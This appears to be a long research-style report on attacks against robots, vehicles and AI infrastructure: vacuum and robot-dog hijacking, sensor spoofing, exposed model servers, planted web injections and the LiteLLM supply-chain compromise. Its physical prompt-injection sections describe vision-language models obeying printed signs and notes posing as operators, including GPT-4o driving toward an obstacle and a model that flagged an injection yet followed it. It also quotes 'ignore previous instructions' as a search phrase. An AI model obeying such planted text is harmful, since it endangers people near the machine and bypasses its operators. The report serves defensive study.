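Each Shark robot vacuum had its own digital certificate, a file that proves a device's identity to the maker's cloud. A researcher known as tokay0 found that the certificates carried far too many permissions, so an attacker who copied one from a single vacuum could send commands to other Shark vacuums in the same region of Amazon's cloud. Tokay0 used one vacuum to control another and obtain its Wi-Fi password, its map of the home and, on models with a camera, live video.

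In 24 hours of watching one region, tokay0 saw more than 1.5 million serial numbers, of which about 674,000 gave a reply associated with the command feature. This is a rough guide to how many vacuums an attacker could have tried to control, and Modern Robotics & A.I. stresses that it is not a count of hacked ones. There is no public evidence that criminals used the flaw.

Unitree's older Go1 robot dog had a comparable problem with its remote-access service. Axios reports that an attacker could watch through the dog's cameras and, if the owner had not changed the default password, take full control of it. Dogs at MIT, Princeton and Carnegie Mellon may have been vulnerable at some point. Makris and Finisterre, who tested the flaw only on each other's robots, could not tell whether Unitree had meant to build a surveillance tool or had been careless. Unitree shut the service down and blamed hackers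 who had illegally obtained its management key. Whichever explanation is right, it is a serious weakness for one key to open the service across a whole product line.

### Why a fleet differs from a single machine

Suppose each of 1,000 robots has a 1% chance of being compromised this year. If their weaknesses are unrelated, the owner should expect to lose about ten and would almost never lose more than 25. If the robots share one flaw, and there is a 1% chance that somebody uses it against all of them, the expected loss is still ten, but the owner has a 99% chance of losing none and a 1% chance of losing the whole fleet. Spare robots protect against unrelated compromises but not against a flaw that the spares share.

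A shared flaw may also make it worthwhile for an attacker to spend three months breaking into a $20,000 robot, which would make little sense for a thief who wanted only one. An attacker who can take over every robot with the flaw could demand a ransom, spy or assemble a botnet, a network of hijacked devices that attack other targets.

The mistakes behind these flaws keep recurring partly because each is convenient. Using one key for every robot simplifies manufacturing. A set-up channel has to accept connections from strangers because a new robot has no registered owner yet. A central account lets the maker help customers and update machines remotely. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey of security research on four-legged robots, describes a better-designed platform with a separate encryption key for each device and cryptographically signed firmware, which would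 have prevented the shared-key part of UniPwn and the forged updates. But separate keys are not enough on their own. The newer G1 had its own key and each Shark vacuum had its own certificate, and in both cases a missing check in the cloud cancelled the benefit.

Central services do make repairs faster. The table compares how makers dealt with the flaws described above.

| Flaw | Where the maker fixed it | What owners had to do |
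|---|---|---|
| Subaru portal | Website, within a day | Nothing |
| Unnamed carmaker's portal | Website, in about a week | Nothing |
| Shark vacuums | Cloud, by 20 July 2026 | Nothing |
| UniBLEed, ownership check | Cloud, about two months after the report | Nothing |
| UniBLEed, flaws in the robot | Firmware 1.5.5.0, not yet checked by Laflamme | Install the update |
| Jeep Cherokee | Recall, plus a block on Sprint's network | Use the USB stick or visit a dealer |
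| G1 radio remote | Next generation of hardware | Buy a new robot |

Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that anyone connected to the internal Wi-Fi of the Vision 60, a robot dog that armed forces use, can steer it and watch through its cameras without a password. INCIBE's advisory on the robot lists no fix. Its maker, Ghost Robotics, is American, so such flaws are not confined to Chinese companies.

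## Misleading a device through what it senses

An attacker can change what a robot, car or ship does without entering its software, by giving its sensors something false to measure. The device then runs its unmodified software on bad information, so the login checks and signed updates that prevent software takeovers don't help.

### Altered objects

A very simple image classifier multiplies each of the *n* numbers in an image by a learned weight *w* and adds up the results. If the total is above zero, it calls the image a stop sign. An attacker who shifts every number by a small amount *ε*, in whichever direction lowers the total, reduces it by

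*ε* (|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … + |*w*ₙ|).

Each term is tiny, but a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, so the sum of the terms can take the total below zero. Real neural networks are more complicated, but they respond to small changes similarly enough for the attack to work.

On a street, the attacker can change only the object, not the whole image. A sign twice as far away covers a quarter as many pixels, and the camera blurs its fine detail. A new angle distorts the attacker's pattern, and different light changes its colours. Attackers compensate by simulating many distances, angles and lighting conditions and choosing the pattern that works best on average. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on sensor attacks, concludes that printed patches are still hard, though not impossible, to use when the vehicle and the object are moving and far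 apart.

A robot arm at a workbench is an easier target. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) describes an arm run by a model that turns camera images and a written task directly into movements. The researchers mounted a printed patch, 18 centimetres square, so that it roughly faced the overhead camera. Over 50 trials per condition, the arm's success rate fell from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another. However, making an arm fail is easier than making it do what the attacker chooses. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that an adversarial object had more effect when more cameras could see it, cutting a robot's success rate by 14.3% to 18.6% when it was visible to one camera and by 31.2% to 39.9% when it was visible to three.

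Results on commercial cars are weaker and less uniform. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs consistently fooled one car's sign recognition. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four recent car models from popular brands, using three published attack methods to make stickers meant to hide stop signs and 25 mph signs from the cars. Carmakers keep their recognition software secret, so the researchers designed each attack on two publicly available image models and hoped it would also work on the cars.

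Researchers tried 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, three times each. Two combinations worked every time, and the other 28 never did. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' tests of their attacks on unfamiliar models.

The two attacks that worked reliably were both among the six tried against one car's recognition of stop signs, so the low average understates that car's vulnerability. The tests also took place at 5 mph in a sunny rooftop car park. A slow car has more time to recognise a sign, which may have made the signs harder to hide than they would be at normal speeds.

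Wang and colleagues think the cars' memory is part of the explanation. Three of the four cars kept a sign in memory until they passed it, even if it was visible for only a second and then hidden for a minute. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack must succeed at every moment when the car might detect it, whereas an attack that creates a fake sign needs to succeed only once. If an attack has an independent 50% chance of success at each of five moments, it hides a real sign about 3% of the time but creates a fake one about 97% of the time. Successive camera images are similar, so the real gap would be smaller.

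Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the one car without it resisted all six attacks and the car that failed had it. Differences between the public image models and the carmakers' software probably matter more.

### False signals

GNSS is the general name for GPS and its Russian, Chinese and European equivalents. A GNSS receiver works out its position from the arrival times of radio signals from satellites. An error of one microsecond in an arrival time changes the apparent distance to a satellite by 300 metres, which is how far the signal travels in that time. The satellites are more than 20,000 kilometres away, and their signals are weaker than the background noise when they reach the ground, according to *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Monitoring Using Low-Cost COTS Receivers* (2025).

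Because received power falls with the square of distance, a transmitter 20 kilometres away has an advantage of

(20,000 / 20)² = 1,000,000

over an equally powerful one on a satellite. Jamming uses this advantage to drown out the real signals. Spoofing sends imitations that make the receiver calculate a false position or time. A careful spoofer starts by matching the real signals and gradually overpowers them, so the receiver never notices a break.

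Lidar measures distance by timing the reflections of its own laser pulses. An attacker who fires other pulses at the sensor can make it detect false objects or miss real ones. Earlier experiments had worked only on vehicles that were stationary or moving at up to 5 km/h. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, describe a roadside device that could aim at a car 110 metres away travelling at 60 km/h. It hid objects from the lidar at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away, which they give as the braking distance at that speed. When they attacked a car controlled by Autoware, a widely used self-driving program, it crashed into a mock parked car.

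Sato and colleagues assumed a straight, flat road and a lidar whose height the attacker knew. Some newer lidars give their pulses a pattern so that they can recognise their own reflections. The attack needed some knowledge of the scanning pattern to work against these lidars, and it succeeded every time only while the car was at least 40 metres away. Many newer lidars also vary the timing of their pulses at random, which defeats the main method of adding false objects. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) used lasers to corrupt a vehicle's estimate of its own position. The error exceeded 4.2 metres, more than the width of a typical lane, with all three positioning algorithms tested. These attacks required specialists and custom equipment, so they are better evidence of what a well-funded attacker could do than of what ordinary criminals could do.

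### Written instructions in the scene

Indirect prompt injection also works through a camera, because a vision-language model may obey text it sees. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) put an obstacle in front of a small robotic car, so that the right decision was to stop. They placed a printed sign, either on the obstacle or to one side, that told the car to proceed, and gave photographs from the car's camera to two models. The table shows how often each model told the car to drive on.

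| Model | No sign | Sign on the obstacle | Sign to one side |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% | 92.5% |
| InternVL | 17.4% | 54.3% | 42.1% |

In one case GPT-4o noted that the car might hit something, then treated the sign as evidence that it was safe to go ahead.

Writing a command on a card often fails. Burbano and colleagues used an automated search to choose a sign's wording and appearance. In a drone-landing task with GPT-4o, a sign with optimised colours but poorly chosen words succeeded 6.3% of the time. Well-chosen words succeeded 25.5% of the time in plain colours and 72.8% in optimised colours. They tested the drone only on images and in a simulator. In 92% of the simulator runs, a sign diverted it to a roof covered in debris.

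The attacker in these tests knew the developer's instructions to the model. In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) assumed an attacker who knew neither the user's request nor the model's inner workings, and could not practise on the device. Their printed text still succeeded more than 80% of the time against a ground vehicle with a camera, despite changes in distance, rotation and lighting.

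Success rates were lower in a test of 20 notes that had not been optimised by an automated search. Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, photographed each note in a real robot's workspace and asked three models to plan how to sort fruit and vegetables into baskets. The robot did not carry out the plans. The notes produced the result the attacker wanted in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. Notes that looked like ordinary labels never worked, but those presented as coming from an operator, a system update or a safety rule worked 57% to 80% of the time on GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on how the user had worded the task.

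Almost every successful attack involved a model that mentioned the note in its explanation, so Samarakoon and colleagues could split the success rate into two parts:

P(success) ≈ P(model mentions the note) × P(model obeys it, if mentioned).

For GPT-4o this is 0.351 × 0.767, or about 27%. For Qwen it is 0.242 × 0.207, or about 5%. Qwen mentioned fewer notes and obeyed a much smaller share of them.

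Telling GPT-4o to ignore text in the scene cut the attack's success rate to 6.7%. Software that covered up all text before the model saw the image cut it to zero for all three models, but would also hide any labels the robot needed to read. The attackers did not adapt to these defences. When Nasr and colleagues retested text-based defences against attackers who did adapt, most of the defences failed.

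None of the models named here was among the newest by December 2026, so current ones may do better. The damage also depends on what the model controls. Avride's cloud model, for example, does not steer its delivery robots.

### What combining sensors and tracking objects can stop

Sensor fusion combines readings from several sensors, so that a false reading from one has less effect. Suppose GPS and lidar each estimate a car's position, with typical errors of *σ*G and *σ*L. A standard method gives more weight to the more precise sensor, so the share of the GPS reading in the result is

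(1/*σ*G²) / (1/*σ*G² + 1/*σ*L²).

If GPS is typically off by 1 metre and lidar by 10 centimetres, GPS gets about 1% of the weight in the combined position estimate. A spoofer who shifts the GPS position by 10 metres then moves the combined estimate by only 10 centimetres. But on a road with few landmarks, the lidar's error might rise to 1 metre. GPS would then get 50% of the weight, and the same false signal would move the estimate by 5 metres. Zhang and colleagues describe an attack in which the spoofer waited for moments when GPS could override the better sensors, and sent the vehicle off the road.

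Fusion also relies on the sensors failing independently, but researchers have designed objects that fool a camera and a lidar at once. Some vehicles use GPS to correct lidar readings for the vehicle's own movement, so a false GPS signal can corrupt them too. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 59 attacks on object detection or positioning. Only four had been tested against sensor fusion, so nobody knows how many of the others would work against it.

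Tracking follows an object from one camera image or lidar scan to the next and discounts detections that appear only briefly, which helps against a patch that works from just one angle. It doesn't stop a steady deception, and it can make a short one last longer, because a few displaced detections may send the tracker along the wrong path. Prediction can also magnify an error. If the software predicts that a distant false car will cross the vehicle's path, the vehicle may brake hard. Checks for sudden jumps in reported position miss a spoofer who shifts it gradually.

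Neither method protects much against written instructions, because the sign is real and the camera has recorded it correctly. A separate system that braked for any obstacle, regardless of the language model's output, would be more useful. It would probably have kept the robotic car in Burbano and colleagues' experiment from hitting the obstacle.

### Interference with aircraft and ships

Researchers carried out all the tests with patches, lasers and signs described above, usually in conditions they had chosen, and most of the attacks on commercial cars failed. Sceptics can fairly doubt that many of these attacks matter outside the laboratory. Satellite-navigation interference, however, affects aircraft and ships every day.

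The best measurements come from IATA, the airlines' trade association. Its *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) uses data that aircraft record automatically, so it does not depend on pilots to report problems.

| Year | GPS signal losses per 1,000 flights |
|---|---|
| 2021 (from August) | 28.1 |
| 2022 | 30.9 |
| 2023 | 39.9 |
| 2024 | 56.1 |
| 2025 (provisional) | 57.1 |

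These figures count lost signals, which solar storms and reflections can cause as well as attacks. They do not identify spoofing, in which the receiver may seem to work normally. AviationPros' *IATA Safety Report Highlights Airport Infrastructure And Ground Handling Risks* gives increases since 2023 of 67% in reported jamming and 193% in reported spoofing, compared with 43% in recorded signal losses. Spoofing itself may be growing faster, or crews may have become better at recognising and reporting it.

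Totals vary widely by source. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ cites more than 430,000 incidents of jamming and spoofing in 2024. EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* reports that ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, recorded only 36,253 interference events between January 2023 and September 2024.

Interference can cause a wrong position and false terrain warnings. IATA found that receivers often took more than 30 minutes to recover. Crews usually have other ways to navigate. *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves* (Katola, 2026) describes a Finnair flight that had to break off its approach to Kuopio in Finland and climb again. The plane then changed runway and landed on time.

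Ships broadcast their positions through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which relies on satellite navigation. On 7 March 2026, a week after the United States attacked Iran, interference affected more than 1,650 ships in the Gulf, according to the ship-tracking company Windward. Some appeared to be on land. Insurance Journal's *Ship Clusters and Speeding Tankers Point to Hormuz Jamming* (2026) describes false clusters of more than 200 vessels, some apparently travelling at over 100 knots. The Maritime Executive's *Constant GPS Jamming Disrupts Navigation in Strait of Hormuz* (2025) reports that an earlier wave affected about 1,600 vessels and, at its peak, disrupted nearly a quarter of the vessels in the region within 24 hours. By 12 April 2026 the interference had become sporadic and localised, according to JMIC (2026), which issues security advisories to ships.

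Much of this interference is not aimed at the ships and aircraft it affects. IATA names armed forces as the largest source of deliberate interference with civil aviation. Faragher, interviewed by Lloyd's List, thinks Iran was trying to close the strait while neighbouring countries had switched on their defences against drones. The sceptics have a point here too, since jamming a whole region is much easier than steering one chosen vessel. But some attackers have tried to steer chosen vessels. *Industry Guidance on the Safe Management of Vessel Transit* (2026), from the shipping association BIMCO, warns that attackers had broadcast false AIS signals near ships' routes to make them change course or speed. It advises crews to rely first on what they can see and what their radar shows.

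Interference with satellite navigation also occurs outside war zones. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) describes a night in January when it affected seven ships approaching Long Beach. *GNSS Signal Interference LATAM-CAR Region* (IATA-ALTA, 2026) reports a significant rise in signal losses over Latin America and the Caribbean since September 2025.

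The Finnair crew could choose another approach, and a ship's officer can look out of the window, but a machine without a crew has only the alternatives its designer gave it. A drone that navigates by satellite alone is therefore more exposed than an airliner, while a pavement robot that navigates by camera and lidar is less vulnerable to jamming.

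## What scans, decoy servers and traffic records show about deployed systems

Evidence about attacks on AI services comes from internet scans, decoy servers, web archives and the traffic that security companies filter for their customers. These services have no shared record of attacks comparable to the airlines' data on lost GPS signals.

### Model servers open to the internet

Ollama is a free program for running downloadable AI models on a user's own hardware. It has no login, but by default only the computer it runs on can reach it. Changing one setting can open it to the internet. Strangers can then use the hardware for free, and *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, by insecurestack, shows that they can also delete the models.

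Scanners can recognise Ollama by its responses, but published counts of open servers range from about 10,000 to 300,000, largely because they count different things.

Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) found 21,100 apparent Ollama servers on one day in September 2025. More than half were on one Amazon network, where over 70% of the machines ran at least 49 different services. No machine at Hetzner, the next largest host, ran more than 26. Real servers seldom run dozens of services, but a decoy may imitate that many to attract attackers. Censys therefore excluded every machine with more than 45 services, which left about 10,600. This rule would miss a decoy that imitated only Ollama. Censys then sent two harmless questions to the remaining servers, and about 1,500 answered at least one. Some of the others may have been overloaded or had no working model, so their silence doesn't show that they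 were protected.

SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with Censys, counted 175,108 addresses over 293 days. More than a third appeared only once. Over half were on networks that include home internet providers, which often reassign addresses, so the total may count one computer several times. About 23,000 addresses produced most of the observations, and that number is a better guide to how many lasting targets there are. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) found 12,269 exposed instances in February 2026, about 1,000 of which had a flaw that gives an attacker full control of the software's environment. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) reports 300,000 internet-facing servers affected by another flaw, which could leak prompts and keys. That figure does not measure how many servers attackers took data from.

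Growth is hard to measure too. The same query on Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, returned 1,139 Ollama servers in September 2025 and more than 25,000 in April 2026, according to insecurestack. Shodan had improved its indexing in the meantime, and its September count was far too low, since Censys found about 10,600 servers that month.

SentinelLABS also reports that nearly half the servers advertised "tool-calling". Ollama lists this capability for any model that can produce a request for a tool, whether or not the owner has connected one. SentinelLABS therefore probably overstates the danger when it treats the listing as a sign that the servers could run code or contact other systems.

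### How many require a login

Marr's *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves* compared several products in early 2026. Marr's team at the security company Intruder searched public records of website certificates for names such as those beginning with "ai." or "llm.", then checked about a million services.

| Product | Use | Found | Open without a login | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | Running models | over 5,200 | 1,652 | about 31% |
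| Langflow | Building agents | over 300 | 25 | about 8% |
| Flowise | Building agents | over 2,650 | 92 | about 3% |
| Open WebUI | Chatting with models | over 12,000 | 24 | 0.2% |

The sample leaves out servers with less obvious names, so the percentages may not hold for the whole internet. But the gap between Ollama and Open WebUI is too large for the sample alone to explain. Open WebUI turns its login on by default, and most owners seem to keep the default settings.

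Marr's team tested the Ollama servers by sending the word "Hello". According to their replies, some handled health problems or managed a company's cloud systems. Others passed requests on to paid models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, so a stranger could use those models at the owner's expense. The team went no further for ethical reasons, so the scan shows that outsiders could get in but not what they could have taken. One open Flowise server displayed the entire design of a company's chatbot service and a list of its stored credentials. It didn't reveal the passwords, but an intruder might still have used the tools those credentials gave access to.

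### Tool servers

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard that Anthropic published in November 2024 for connecting AI models to tools such as databases and command lines. MCP servers do not use a predictable port, so Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, looked for them in eleven kinds of source, including code-sharing sites and tool directories. Padilla confirmed 640 servers in July 2026, a small and not necessarily typical part of the 21,000 or more that Censys had detected by May.

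Padilla ran security tests on 414 of the servers, and 91.8% lacked OAuth, a common standard for controlling access. Servers without OAuth aren't necessarily open to anyone, because they can require a password or key instead. More worryingly, the 640 servers offered 687 tools that could run system commands and had no access controls.

The tests found 68 vulnerabilities, including SQL injection, though some of the evidence was indirect. Padilla concluded that one server would send an attacker's requests into its cloud provider's internal network because the server took 11.9 seconds to respond instead of 0.3. The delay fits that explanation but does not show that the server would have returned anything secret.

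Padilla confirmed 464 servers in one round, and 41.6% of them had disappeared three days later. Padilla takes this as a sign that developers publish servers without a security review. Many of the servers may also have been short experiments that gave no access to anything valuable. If so, a high rate of flaws matters less than it seems.

Check Point Research reviewed 10,000 MCP servers and found weaknesses in 40%. It also reports that thousands of control panels for OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, were open to takeover. It searched about 46,500 published code packages and found 428 that accidentally included a settings file from Anthropic's coding agent. In roughly 33 of those packages, or about one in 13, the file contained working credentials.

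### What attackers do to decoys

A honeypot is a decoy server with no legitimate users, so anyone who connects is scanning, doing research or attacking. GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs* reports 91,403 attack sessions on decoy Ollama servers between October 2025 and January 2026. According to SOCRadar's *Enumeration Campaign*, 80,469 of these sessions (88%) took place between 28 December and 8 January.

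GreyNoise identified two campaigns. One tried to make the decoys connect to a machine the attacker controlled. SecurityWeek's *LLMs in Attacker Crosshairs, Warns Threat Intel Firm* notes that this campaign used a public security-testing service, so some of the activity may have come from researchers looking for flaws to report. The other campaign looked for badly configured servers that would give free access to paid models. *First Publicly Confirmed Threat Actor Targeting AI Systems* quotes GreyNoise's view that a professional was building a list of targets. The campaign's overlap with addresses already known for exploiting software flaws supports this view, but being listed as a target doesn't mean a server was compromised.

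Later decoys recorded attempted attacks as well as searches. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* describes nearly 10,000 attempts, some of which exploited a critical flaw in LiteLLM within five days of its disclosure. LiteLLM is a gateway that passes requests to many companies' models and often holds the access keys for all of them. Zenity also saw attackers use hijacked AI services to run hacking agents against other organisations.

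Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* found that attackers mostly wanted computing power for cryptocurrency mining and keys to paid models. Some knew the software well enough to take LiteLLM's master key, which was not in any file, from the running program's memory. One hid a mining program in a folder with the same name as the one Anthropic's coding agent uses, where an administrator might overlook it.

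Wiz also reports that attackers used prompt injection to make agents run commands. The injected command made the agent's computer look up an internet address that the attacker was monitoring, so the attacker could see that the injection had worked. In successful attacks, the attackers ultimately installed mining software. However, Wiz recorded the commands but not the text that caused them, so it is inferring that prompt injection was the cause. It gives no totals for attempts or successes.

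### Planted instructions on web pages

The most careful count of hidden instructions on the web is *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026), which searched 1.2 billion addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". The search found 27,860 matches, many of them in tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. Checking left 12,075 real injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million, across 285 hosts.

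Khodayari and colleagues added injections from Censys and Shodan, for a total of 15,387, and sorted them by purpose. More than half were meant to make an AI system produce rubbish, such as random numbers. Thousands were defensive instructions to AI systems, either not to copy personal information or to reveal that they were bots. About 1,500 promoted a product, source or person. Only 13 were meant to extract secrets. Most of the injections in the web archive came from the sites' own operators, so many are better described as protests against data collection than as attacks.

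Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of the instructions by asking 13 models to summarise the pages containing them, supplying each page in four formats. The models followed the instructions in 81 of 5,200 trials, or 1.6%. The highest rate was 8%, for small models given plain text. Models given the page's underlying code followed the instructions less often, partly because the code showed that the text was hidden and partly because long pages caused some models to fail altogether. Commercial models followed the instructions in 5 of 800 trials. In six trials, a model flagged the injection but still followed it.

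These results are for summaries, not for agents with access to email or payments. The search also missed instructions in images, in most languages other than English, on pages behind a login and on sites that show them only to AI visitors. A capable attacker would probably use one of these hiding places, so the count is a minimum and likely excludes the most dangerous cases.

Google searched several monthly versions of the same archive and found mainly pranks, marketing and attempts to deter AI systems. Malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not say how many there were. It found few that used the more advanced methods researchers had already published.

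Some injections reach users through links instead of pages. According to Check Point Research, Microsoft found 50 cases, from 31 companies, of "Summarize with AI" links that also contained an instruction for the user's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. The companies were trying to skew recommendations, not steal anything.

### Detected attacks and successful ones

Check Point Research reports that detections of long malicious inputs rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, approaching 1% of what it observed in May, while detections of short ones stayed roughly level. It attributes the rise to indirect prompt injection because web pages and documents tend to be long. This is a reasonable guess, but the company did not sort the detections by where the text came from. On its marketing page, *The data and trends shaping the 2026 AI threat landscape*, the company omits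 the uncertainty and states that indirect injections "Rose Fivefold In 3 Months".

A detection means only that a filter flagged some text. If *a* is the share of inputs that are attacks, *s* the share of attacks the filter catches and *f* the share of harmless inputs it wrongly flags, the detection rate is

*a* × *s* + (1 − *a*) × *f*.

Suppose one input in 1,000 is an attack, and the filter catches 90% of attacks but wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless inputs. It will flag about 0.59% of inputs, and about 85% of those flags will be false alarms. So if the filter flags about 1% of inputs, few of those may be real attacks. The percentage flagged could also rise without more attacks, either because customers gave their agents longer documents, which can trigger more false alarms, or because Check Point changed the filter.

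A correctly detected attack may still have failed because the filter blocked the text, the model ignored it, or the agent lacked permission to carry out its instructions. Successful attacks are also the most likely to be missing from the figures, since filters count only the attacks they recognise. Contestants who wrote attacks for particular models in the 2026 competition succeeded in about 3% of attempts, but there is no equivalent figure for ordinary use.

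### Botnets of cameras, routers and television boxes

Criminals have exploited ordinary networked devices on a much larger scale. In 2016 the Mirai botnet took over cameras, routers and video recorders by trying a short list of default passwords, and its owners used it to flood websites with traffic. Antonakakis and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, measured it by monitoring millions of unused internet addresses. No one has a normal reason to contact these addresses, and Mirai's searches for new victims carried a recognisable mark. They found that the botnet peaked at about 600,000 devices.

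Several recent networks are larger, and many of their devices are cheap television boxes running Android. In July 2025 Google said that the BadBox 2.0 network had infected more than 10 million devices, some before they were sold. The Chinese research group XLab measured another network, Kimwolf, by taking over one of the domain names that infected devices contacted for instructions. About 2.7 million IP addresses connected over three days in December 2025, but no more than 1.83 million on any one day. XLab preferred the lower figure because home IP addresses change, so the same device can be counted more than once. Counting addresses can also give too low a total, since several infected devices in one home usually share an address.

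Estimates for Aisuru, a network of routers and cameras, differ even more. XLab put it at about 300,000 devices in September 2025, while the internet company Cloudflare estimated between 1 million and 4 million later that year. Even the lowest estimate shows that a weakness shared across a cheap product is worth exploiting, though nobody has yet shown the same for humanoid robots.

### Counts of AI vulnerabilities

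Public databases list more and more flaws in AI software, but the totals depend heavily on who is looking for them. Padilla's project produced 68 advisories, of which 49 were still secret when the paper appeared. Publishing them will raise the count, although the flaws already existed. Marr reports that OpenClaw, under its earlier name, ClawdBot, averaged 1.5 new entries a day in early 2026. It had just become famous, so many people were examining it.

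The count also depends on how "vulnerability" and "AI-related" are defined. Ollama's developers deliberately left out a login, but the security company Tenable rates an Ollama server without one as a critical vulnerability, with the maximum score of 10. "AI-related" may mean flaws in AI products or flaws that AI tools discovered, such as the 442 that VulnCheck traced to Anthropic, most of which are in ordinary software.

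The number of reported flaws can rise while security improves, if developers fix them. The state of installed software is more informative than the number of reports. Marr found that over 90% of the installations of one AI tool had serious known flaws. A week later, after researchers disclosed another flaw, every installation was known to be vulnerable. The disclosure gave attackers a public description of a flaw the servers already had.

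### What outside observers miss

Scans miss the private networks where companies keep many of their most valuable systems, and the many MCP servers that run only on the user's own computer. Decoys attract attackers who search widely, but attackers targeting a particular company have no reason to visit one, and skilled intruders may recognise a decoy.

Quiet intrusions leave even less evidence. Check Point Research writes that in most of the AI-assisted attacks it studied, the attackers' mistakes or the AI provider's monitoring, rather than the victims' defences, revealed the use of AI. More careful attackers who ran their own models would have avoided both the mistakes and the monitoring.

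Most of these measurements also come from companies that sell protection against the danger they describe, which gives them a reason to publish alarming figures and choose the broadest definition of an attack. Wiz and Intruder both end their accounts by recommending their own products. This incentive does not make the companies' data worthless. Censys, which sells scanning services, halved its own count of Ollama servers after looking for decoys.

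## Reported compromises of AI suppliers and AI companies

Scans and decoys reveal little about attacks that target a specific company, but victims and investigators sometimes publish full accounts of these attacks. In the best-documented cases of 2026, attackers got in through something the victim relied on, such as a software package or a contractor, or something it had to accept from strangers, such as an uploaded file.

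### How a security scanner led attackers to LiteLLM

Trivy is a free program from Aqua Security that checks software for known flaws. Thousands of projects run it automatically whenever they build a new version. The scanner has to read most of what is on the build machine, including passwords and keys, so anyone who controls Trivy can collect secrets from the projects that run it.

In late February 2026 an attacker exploited a badly configured automatic process in Trivy's code repository and stole a service account's access token. Aqua began replacing its credentials but missed some, according to *Two alleged TeamPCP members arrested and charged* (Otto, 2026). Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor* quotes Aqua's slightly different explanation, that it did not replace them all at once and the attackers may have seen the new ones. Either way, a criminal group called TeamPCP had working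 credentials on 19 March. It used them to tamper with Trivy's add-on for the code-hosting site GitHub, redirecting 76 of the add-on's 77 version labels to code that stole secrets. The real scan still ran and gave its normal output, so users saw nothing wrong.

LiteLLM, the gateway program that often holds a company's keys to many AI models, used Trivy. Its build process did not specify which version of Trivy to install, as Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* explains. The malicious version of Trivy stole the token that LiteLLM used to publish on PyPI, the public library from which Python programmers download packages. On 24 March the attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC and 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. Both searched the computer for passwords, cloud keys and cryptocurrency wallets and sent what they found to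 the attackers. Version 1.82.7 did this only when a program loaded the gateway, but 1.82.8 did it whenever Python started.

According to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), a bug exposed the malware in LiteLLM version 1.82.8 by making it start copies of itself until it crashed an engineer's machine. The engineer had not chosen to install LiteLLM, which came with an add-on for a code editor.

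Trend Micro thinks the malware could otherwise have run unnoticed for days or weeks, but that may be too pessimistic. When attackers compromised another package, telnyx, in the same campaign, PyPI received the first report after 1 hour and 45 minutes, not much longer than for LiteLLM. However, researchers were already looking for the group's work by then.

### How long the packages were available, and how many systems took them

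LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* gives 46 minutes, ending when PyPI quarantined them at 11:25 UTC. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes. An NHS Digital cyber alert for England's health service puts the quarantine at 13:38, almost three hours after the first upload.

PyPI's figure is the most reliable, because PyPI imposed the quarantine and holds the records. It received the first report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, so no earlier than 11:58. FutureSearch says it made that first report, yet the quarantine time it gives, 11:25, is before PyPI received it. PyPI doesn't say which of the two uploads it counted from, but its figure implies a quarantine between 13:11 and 13:24, fairly close to NHS Digital's time. LiteLLM is also more cautious in its advice than in its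 40-minute figure, telling users to check anything they installed up to 16:00, by which time it had worked with PyPI to delete the packages.

The longer period also explains the conflicting download counts. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) gives 102,293 for version 1.82.8 and 16,846 for 1.82.7, a total of 119,139. FutureSearch's count of 46,996 covers only the first 46 minutes. If both counts are right, about 72,000 downloads, or 61%, came after FutureSearch thought the danger was over.

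Nobody knows how many systems these downloads reached. A build server that starts afresh for each job may download the same package dozens of times a day, while a company that downloads it once may copy it to many machines. Many of those who downloaded 1.82.7 never loaded the gateway, so the malware did nothing on their systems. The number of affected systems was probably well below 119,000. G DATA's *LiteLLM in the crosshairs* (2026) says hundreds of thousands of systems may have downloaded the packages in around 40 minutes, which is more than the total downloads from PyPI.

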